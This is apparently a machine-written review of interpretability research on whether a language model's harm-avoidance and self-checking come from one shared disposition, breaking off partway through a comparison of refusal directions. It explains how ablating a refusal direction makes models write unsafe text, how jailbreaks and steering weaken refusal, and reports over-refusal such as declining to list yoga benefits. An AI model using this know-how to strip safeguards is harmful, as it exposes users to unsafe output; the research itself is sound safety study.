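# Do harm-avoidance and self-checking share one underlying cautiousness disposition in language models?

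## Two kinds of caution and how to test whether they are one

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that turn these models into chatbots and software agents train them to hold back when an answer could hurt somebody or could be wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these two kinds of caution separately, with different data and tests, but one internal tendency could produce both. If so, a developer who trains a model out of needless refusals could unintentionally make it less likely to admit ignorance.

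Requests for a phone number illustrate both kinds of caution. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built prompts on the pattern "How can I find the phone number for …?" and filled the blank with either a real person whose number is private or a fictional person. A well-behaved model declines both requests, perhaps in almost the same words. It declines the first because an answer would expose the person, and the second because no number exists, so it has no true answer to give.

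The first reply is a case of harm-avoidance, which is any behaviour that keeps a model from causing harm. Refusing a dangerous request counts. So does leaving a folder alone when an instruction to free up disk space would have an agent delete the only copy of somebody's work. The second reply is a case of self-checking, which is behaviour that guards against the model's own errors. Admitting ignorance, expressing doubt and verifying a result all belong here, as when a model partway through a long multiplication goes back a step and redoes it. An observer can record all of these from a transcript without opening the network. A cautiousness disposition would be something inside: a single cause that raised or lowered harm-avoidance and self-checking together. It is a hypothesis, and it may not exist. (Personality psychologists also use the phrase "harm avoidance", for a worry-prone human temperament,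 which is a different thing.)

Much of the research concerns abstention, which means withholding an answer for any reason. A safety refusal is declining because an answer could do harm or break a rule, a knowledge refusal is declining for lack of knowledge, and over-refusal is declining a harmless, answerable request. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends that a system abstain when the query has no answer, when the model's confidence in its response is too low, or when the query or response conflicts with human values. These criteria describe how a system should behave and leave open whether a trained network handles the three conditions in one place or in several. Direct comparisons by Son and colleagues and in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) find partial overlap between safety and knowledge refusals. One would expect the most overlap in refusals,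 because both kinds end in similar sentences. A model that rechecks its arithmetic usually goes on to answer, and an agent that avoids deleting a folder may never refuse a request, so studying refusals alone covers only part of each kind of caution.

### Four possible answers

The simplest hypothesis is that one disposition drives both harm-avoidance and self-checking. The network would have a single internal variable for something like "go carefully here", and signs of danger and signs of likely error would both affect it. A weaker hypothesis is that the network detects danger and ignorance separately, but both signals feed into a later shared mechanism that makes the model decline or pause. The two behaviours could also be independent, so that a model's harm-avoidance would not help predict its self-checking. They could even oppose each other. For example, a model that reasons at length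 might catch more of its mistakes but also arrive at a charitable reading of a dangerous request.

These answers predict different effects on self-checking if somebody changes the network so that the model refuses more harmful requests.

| Answer | Admissions of ignorance | Rechecking of a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| One disposition | Rise, if the change acts on the disposition itself | Rises, on the same condition |
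| Shared step | Rise only if the change reaches that step | No change, unless the shared step is a pause |
| Independence | No change | No change |
| Opposition | Fall | Falls |

Rechecking is the most useful measure for distinguishing one disposition from a shared step, because a shared way of declining would raise both kinds of refusal. A test that measured only refusals would mistake it for a shared disposition. Real models may not fit a single row. Signals could stay separate in early layers and merge later, or a model could have one arrangement for conversation and another for actions.

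### Finding a direction and intervening on it

Researchers test such predictions on a network's activations. For every token it processes, the network holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model, and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. The running total is the residual stream. If a concept or a behaviour leaves a consistent trace there, subtraction can find it. One runs the model on prompts from condition $A$ and from condition $B$, and takes the mean activation in $A$ minus the mean in $B$:

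$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A}\mathbf{x}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B}\mathbf{x}(p)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$ at a chosen layer and token position. The result is the difference-in-means direction. Whatever the two sets of prompts have in common cancels, and whatever differs between them on average remains, whether or not the researcher meant it to. (Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, come from the same kind of subtraction.)

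Two interventions use the direction. Steering adds a multiple of it while the model runs, and ablation removes the component of the activation that lies along it:

$$\text{steering: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength and is negative for subtraction, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount regardless of the prompt, while ablation removes only the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ that each activation already has.

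The best-known use of these operations is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, since replaced by newer ones. They used 128 harmful instructions as condition $A$ and 128 harmless ones as condition $B$, and computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each of the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. They kept the candidate that best removed refusal under ablation and best induced it under steering while changing little else.

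Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe text. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article about a president's supposed heroin habit, which it had refused to write without ablation. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B would not list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

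Arditi and colleagues call the vector a refusal direction because of what it does, but they concede that it could represent "harm" or "danger", as the yoga reply also suggests. Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones cannot show which it represents, because the model refused nearly every harmful prompt.

When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights so that a model could no longer write to the refusal direction, scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic mostly stayed within the margin of error. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the largest model in each of the five families lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because TruthfulQA has whole categories on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics models tend to refuse. The lower scores may therefore not be a sign that self-checking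 weakens along with harm-avoidance.

Later work weakens the clue further. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtraction. They adjusted a random vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. They also penalized any change to the model's replies to harmless prompts. On average, ablating the trained direction lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Gemma 2 9B, which scores 61.1 unmodified, fell to 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction and to 56.7 with the trained one. A good part of the loss therefore came from the choice of vector rather than from removing refusal.

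This literature also often uses probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to tell two conditions apart. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, it usually computes $\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1 and the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ is itself a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts an activation into a long list of mostly zeros, $\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{x})$, with very few nonzero entries, and then reconstructs the activation from that list as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = g(\mathbf{z})$. Each entry is a feature with its own direction, and many features are interpretable as concepts.

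In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for features associated with refusal. For each feature, they took the share of correctly refused prompts on which it was active and subtracted the corresponding share for correctly answered benign prompts. They kept the ten features with the largest difference. Averaging those features' directions gives another steering vector, and setting the features to zero gives another form of ablation.

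### Recognising harm is separate from refusing

Harm-avoidance itself has distinct parts. To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected four groups of instructions: harmful ones that a model refused, harmless ones it accepted, harmless ones it wrongly refused, and harmful ones it wrongly accepted. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's marker for the end of the user's turn.

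At the end of the instruction, the mismatched prompts clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction that the model went on to accept still lay closer to the other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by what the model was about to do, and the same instruction lay with the accepted ones. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction (the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction) had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

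Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a reply-inversion test, in which the model answers affirmatively if it recognises harm. They place a request, such as one for help making a cake, inside a question about it: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'". Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake request. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the unsteered answer is "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes it to "No".

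Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction makes words of refusal more likely. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. In this test, "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a negative word that a refusal direction would make more likely, so the model's continued "No" cannot show that its judgement was unchanged. Either way, the two directions clearly have different effects.

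A follow-up, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), extends the separation to models that reason in writing before they answer, with a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS. Its causal evidence is weaker. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it flipped none in Llama when the experimenters repeated the run with steering of matched size and a random direction for comparison.

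The separation also appears when safety fails. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed large. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left its harmfulness signal mostly unchanged. In Qwen2, a detector they built on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of persuasively worded harmful prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful prompts. Training can reconnect the two signals, and *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method designed to do so.

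Self-checking and harm-avoidance could therefore be linked in at least two ways. A model's doubt could be connected to its recognition of harm, to its declining, or to both. A direction taken from the last tokens of a prompt is mainly evidence about declining. If the two kinds of caution overlap at that position, a shared step of declining explains the overlap at least as well as a single cautious disposition does.

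### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest way to test whether the two kinds of caution share a disposition is to measure the cosine between their directions. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance. But much of each direction is still not shared. If both vectors have length one, the component of each that is perpendicular to the other has length 0.87.

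A high cosine can also come from the wording of the prompts. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended single words such as "bomb" to unrelated prompts. Different harm words shifted the activations in much the same way. On prompts that all eight of their models had answered, adding a harm word raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points. A direction that contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones will pick up some of this vocabulary effect, and so will a second direction if its prompts use similar words. This can be avoided by matching the prompts, as Son and colleagues do when they pair each refused prompt with a nearly identical one that the model should answer.

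A low cosine between two vectors can also mislead, because the vectors may still have similar effects on behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used two different methods to extract vectors for traits such as formality and sentiment. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet trait classifiers could hardly distinguish the outputs produced by steering with either member of a pair. They explain that adding a small multiple $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the activations changes the output by roughly $\alpha J\mathbf{v}$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each activation. Many vectors $\mathbf{v}_0$ satisfy $J\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, and adding any of them to $\mathbf{v}$ changes the vector without changing its effect on behaviour. The classifiers would also have found little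 difference if neither vector changed the output much, so the experiment is better taken as a warning than as a measurement of how often dissimilar vectors have the same effect.

Even an exact right angle does not make two directions independent. Where $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are orthogonal, removing $\mathbf{v}$ from an activation leaves the component along $\mathbf{r}$ untouched, but only at that layer. The later layers compute non-linear functions of everything they receive. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both across the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either one weakened the other in the later layers. They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

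$$\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu)$$

Ablating one direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere downstream. They then searched for refusal directions that meet this standard and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them at once let more harmful requests through, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. They also found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. All of these directions came from training towards the same target replies, which may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

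Even if a model's harm direction and doubt direction were orthogonal, that would not prove they are independent. Similarly, if ablating one refusal direction leaves self-checking unchanged, self-checking may still be connected to another part of the refusal mechanism.

A second test is to train a probe to detect one condition, such as harm, and check whether it also detects the other, such as ignorance. If it does, the activations carry some information common to both conditions, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information, and the probe's direction need not be the only one that carries it. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained probes for 55 categories of harm on Llama-3.1-8B, removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, which still reached high accuracy. Failed transfer is just as hard to interpret, because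 a probe can miss even its own concept when the style of the prompts changes. The same probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts of the familiar kind but 65% on prompts from other datasets, which is not very surprising with ten prompts per category.

Intervening on one behaviour and measuring the other comes closest to testing a cause, but steering disturbs models in general. According to *The Rogue Scalpel*, even steering in a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness", an apparently unrelated trait, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Across the six models in that study, such changes correlated with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. *Safety Cost of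 Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector does not fully restore safety, so overlap apparently explains only part of the effect.

A cross-intervention therefore needs controls, and Zhang and colleagues provide a good example. They steered at several strengths in both directions and checked that refusal rose and fell accordingly. They compared the result with random directions of equal length, which changed refusal by at most two points, and with random directions scaled up until they disturbed replies to benign prompts equally. Such controls can show that an effect is specific to a direction, but not whether it comes from a disposition or from a final step that many causes can trigger. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, yet steering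 along any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion. Strong steering may trigger the same final step whichever direction is used.

Training provides even weaker evidence, because it changes many weights at once. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), fine-tuning a Qwen model to detect when someone was steering it raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even with no steering applied. According to the paper, the fine-tuning probably wore away some of the earlier safety training. If harm-avoidance and self-checking both decline after further training, they may share a cause, or the training may have damaged each separately. A comparison run with equally heavy training on unrelated material helps distinguish these explanations.

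The remaining approach is to test whether models that score high on one kind of caution also score high on the other, using only their outputs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks over 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77%. The first of the three was strictness of refusal: models that refused harmful requests more often also refused harmless ones more often. A second factor, defined by the benchmarks TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, had a correlation of 0.01 with strictness.

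That seems to favour independence, but differences between models also reflect what each developer chose to train for. Two behaviours could share a mechanism inside every model and still vary separately across models if some developers worked harder on one and some on the other. The second factor is also an imperfect measure of self-checking. TruthfulQA scores whether answers are true, and a well-informed model can answer truthfully without doubting or rechecking itself. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a responsible model should decline.

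## How models register doubt and check their own work

Self-checking, like harm-avoidance, has distinct parts. A model asked for the birthday of a nonexistent athlete has to recognise that it lacks the fact, and it may or may not then express its doubt. A model can also verify a result during written reasoning without lacking any knowledge. If these three abilities have different causes, self-checking is not a single thing that a cautiousness disposition could drive, and any comparison with harm-avoidance depends on which ability a researcher picks.

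### Declining as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a model recognises missing knowledge. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, mainly using attribution graphs, which map how the features active on a prompt contribute to each other and to one chosen output token. In one example, they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognise the name and apologised that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

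Two pathways compete to produce the first word of that reply. Features related to sports make the model more likely to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features makes it more likely to apologise. The "can't answer" features get much of their input from features that fire on almost any exchange between a user and an assistant, and additional input from features for unfamiliar names. The model therefore declines by default and answers only if something suppresses the "can't answer" features.

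Michael Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical".

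This circuit also suggests how some hallucinations arise, in which a model presents invented information as fact. Asked for a paper by the deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Inhibiting the known-answer features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, these features stayed inactive and the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper. Recognising Karpathy's name apparently suppressed the default "can't answer" response even though the model did not have the fact requested.

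This evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

Harmful requests lead to refusal through a different mechanism. The same paper examines a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Features for particular dangers, which fire mostly on ordinary documents, feed a second set of features that respond to many kinds of harmful request in a conversation, and this second set activates refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues also trained feature dictionaries only on pretraining text and found very few refusal features in them. They suggest that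 a model learns many separate categories of harm from pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these categories to a general detector of harmful requests. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen refusal-related features were consistently influential and fell loosely into several groups, so the mechanism is probably more complicated than a single switch.

Evidence of danger triggers safety refusals, while evidence of knowledge suppresses refusals due to lack of knowledge. This makes a common origin less likely, but both inputs could still feed a common variable with opposite signs. The case studies do not show whether the two pathways meet before the model produces an apology.

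### Features for known and unknown entities

Lindsey and colleagues were following up on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find entity features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Ferrando's team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active at the last token of unknown names than of known ones, or the reverse, much as Joad and colleagues scored features for refusal. To find a feature that works for entities in general, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. The best features were in the middle layers.

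On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering along the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Editing the weights so that the model could not write to this direction greatly reduced refusals, while activating the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. All these effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders used to find these features came from the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat fine-tuning therefore seems to have made refusals depend on an entity-recognition mechanism that the base model already had.

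Steering along the unknown-entity feature also made certain attention heads attend less to the tokens of an entity's name. These heads normally retrieve the entity's attributes from those tokens, so the steering may make the model less able to recall the answer, not only more inclined to decline.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the entity features affect expressed doubt. They asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given entity, allowing only "yes" or "no". The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering along these features had almost fully controlled whether the model declined, but it shifted the yes-or-no answers only slightly in the expected direction. This is a reason to measure recognition and expressed doubt separately, although a one-word answer is a narrow test of expressed doubt.

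A model can also recognise an entity without having correct information about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, which extends this work beyond English, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering still works on this mistaken belief.

### Hallucinations about familiar subjects

If known-entity features can stop a model from declining to answer when it lacks the fact, errors about familiar subjects should be harder to catch than errors about obscure ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by having Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates him with that city. The researchers call this an associated hallucination. If the model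 has no information about a Brenda Johnston but gives "Portland" as her birthplace, the hallucination is unassociated.

To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted. They counted an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

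The network's activations were similar for associated hallucinations and correct answers. A probe on the last token's activations separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated ones with only 0.69. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's probability for its answer separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, and associated ones with 0.49. Associated hallucinations made up 14% of answers about the most-viewed group of Wikipedia subjects and 1% of answers about the least-viewed group.

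Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to decline. They trained it on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, with the answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged. On new prompts, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, which is no higher than the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it declined 33% of new prompts that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones, so the training generalised poorly even to new cases of the same type.

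Their explanation is that unassociated hallucinations share an internal pattern that a model can learn to detect through fine-tuning. At layer 25, the activations for unassociated cases had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 among associated cases and among correct answers. The evidence comes from short factual completions in two fairly small models, and the cut-off between the two types is somewhat arbitrary. Still, it suggests that training a model to admit ignorance may mostly teach it to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects. A model could become more cautious in this sense and remain just as likely to make confident errors about famous people.

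### Uncertainty and error

Models carry some signal of uncertainty beyond whether they recognise a name. Ferrando and colleagues excluded prompts that Gemma 2B declined to answer and looked for features that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation.

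Being uncertain is different from being wrong, and Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four answer probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability across several options. They looked for features of uncertainty by comparing uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones, and for features of incorrectness by comparing confident wrong answers with confident correct ones. In Llama, 700 features responded only to uncertainty, 255 only to incorrectness and 102 to both.

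Suppressing the uncertainty features often hurt the model's performance, and suppressing the worst single one lowered accuracy by 10 points. Of the 137 incorrectness features tested, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy. These features seem to accompany errors without doing much to cause or prevent them. Suppressing 55 of the mixed features together made the model far more confident, reducing entropy by about 75%, but raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0%.

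Which of the three categories a feature falls into can depend on how the questions are divided by confidence. Patel and colleagues first compared only the most and least confident quarters of the questions. When they split all the questions at the median instead, just 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, and most of the rest moved into the mixed group.

Probes that predict whether an answer will be right are also hard to interpret, because the question alone is often enough to predict this. For example, a model is likely to get a question wrong if it is about an event after the model's training cut-off. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore compared each probe with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its wording, domain and expected difficulty. On Kazei's own 784 questions, the correctness probe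 for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best of these classifiers by at most three points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions, more than twice Qwen's margin on the same sets. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its margin when Kazei moved it between datasets.

Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. The comparison shows that a result about self-knowledge in one model may not hold in another of similar size, but it can't show that the refusal training caused the difference.

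### Rechecking during reasoning

Models check their work partway through written reasoning, so researchers have to extract the direction for self-verification from passages the model has written rather than from the end of a prompt. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues generated reasoning on 500 tasks with small models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o then labelled passages as "uncertainty estimation" where the model stated its own uncertainty, and as "backtracking" where it abandoned its current approach for another.

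For each label and layer, Venhoff and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction between passages with that label and the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage, where the model makes the transition. They chose the layer where adding the direction would most change the next-token prediction, according to a fast approximation. They skipped early layers where the direction mainly matched particular words.

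Venhoff and colleagues found that, on 50 new tasks, adding the direction for a behaviour increased that behaviour and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The uncertainty and backtracking directions had a moderate positive cosine similarity. The researchers nevertheless consider the two behaviours fundamentally different mechanisms, which is a strong conclusion to draw from steering each behaviour with its own direction. They also measured only how much of the text showed a behaviour, so their results don't show whether the extra backtracking corrected any mistakes.

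*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives evidence that a backtracking direction does more than make words such as "wait" more likely. A vector computed from a base model's activations triggered backtracking in the reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model, even though the vector did not favour backtracking words when projected onto the vocabulary. Vectors from later layers did favour such words but were less effective for steering.

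Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested the link between doubt and rechecking more directly. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they appended an unfinished sentence about its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 and measured the probability of each digit. They used the difference in means between high-confidence and low-confidence proposals as a confidence direction. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction by contrasting final proposals, after which the model stops reasoning, with earlier ones.

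The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028, yet they had similar effects on backtracking. In Olmo 3, the probability of a backtracking word differed by 0.59 between steering up and steering down with the confidence direction, and by 0.56 with the commitment direction. Stated confidence differed by 4.7 points on the ten-point scale with the confidence direction, but by only 1.1 with the commitment direction. Changing confidence therefore changes rechecking, but a direction fitted to the decision to stop has much less effect on confidence.

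This is the best evidence that expressed doubt and verification share a cause. It fits a process in which an estimate of confidence comes before the choice between stopping and rechecking, which resembles the split that Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal. If a cautiousness disposition exists, the confidence direction would be a more promising place to look for it than a direction that only controls words such as "wait" and "but".

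Cheng and colleagues also found that steering models towards confidence after an intermediate proposal made them write 1,323 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Steering towards doubt added 2,511 tokens. In a more realistic test, the researchers steered weakly towards confidence, either from the start of the response or only after the first 5,000 tokens.

| Model | Length, steering from the start | Accuracy, steering from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
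|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

The loss on hard problems was larger than the averages show. Olmo's accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8% when steering was applied from the start, and to 79.2% when it was delayed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that too much confidence early on prevents the model from backtracking at steps where doing so would help.

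### Detecting a problem and acting on it

Most rechecking in these models does not follow an error. In 84% to 89% of responses, the models that Cheng and colleagues studied proposed only one distinct answer, but on average they proposed it about five to nine times before stopping. Sometimes a model stopped without expressing confidence in its answer, remarking that it had spent enough time and would go with what it had. The amount of rechecking is therefore a poor measure of how well a model notices mistakes.

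The same gap appears when models should admit ignorance. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families on questions with no definite answer or with necessary information missing. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer with its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention:

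$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score, or logit, of token $t$ for input $x$. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains tokens that begin phrases such as "don't know", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all other tokens. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the sign matched the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.81, so the models registered that something was missing, but the margin was still positive for 27% of those questions.

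Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small set of attention heads and other components, typically about 5% of the network. Components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately was 12.2 points more accurate than the margin at deciding when to abstain. The network therefore contained some information about whether a question was unanswerable that was lost when the contributions were added up.

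This seems to contradict the default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models and questions differ, though, and an unfamiliar name may trigger a mechanism that a missing document does not. The labels in the Commit-Abstain Circuit may also mislead. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components labelled as favouring answering, models switched from abstaining to answering much more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). They explain that these components help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than simply pushing the model towards answering.

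An intervention can make a model begin a refusal without completing it. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found three directions for knowledge refusal, 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the activations along any of them made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of the replies became full refusals. The others went back to answering. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact.

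Kazei concludes that the direction controls the opening of the reply rather than the knowledge behind it. Qwen's unmodified behaviour also suggests this. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training cut-off. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong.

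## Does refusing harm use the same direction as admitting ignorance?

Published cosines between a safety-refusal direction and a knowledge-refusal direction range from slightly below zero (Aaliyan, 2026, *Two Refusals or One?*) to 0.79 (Son and colleagues). Both studies tested Gemma 2 9B, with a cosine of 0.12 in one and 0.71 in the other, so differences between models cannot fully explain the range. Intervention results also conflict. Removing the safety direction barely changed how readily Aaliyan's model admitted ignorance, but in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, subtracting a harm direction made a model invent an actress.

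### Matched prompts and a large overlap

Son and colleagues wrote their prompts in sets of four. In the set about phone numbers, one refusal prompt names a character from a novel and the other names a woman who lives in the user's apartment building. The controls replace them with the Library of Congress and the building's management office, which makes both questions answerable.

The researchers started from 600 candidate pairs of refusal prompts and ended with 213 complete sets. In the last filtering step, they kept a set only if all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a copy of each fine-tuned on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals.

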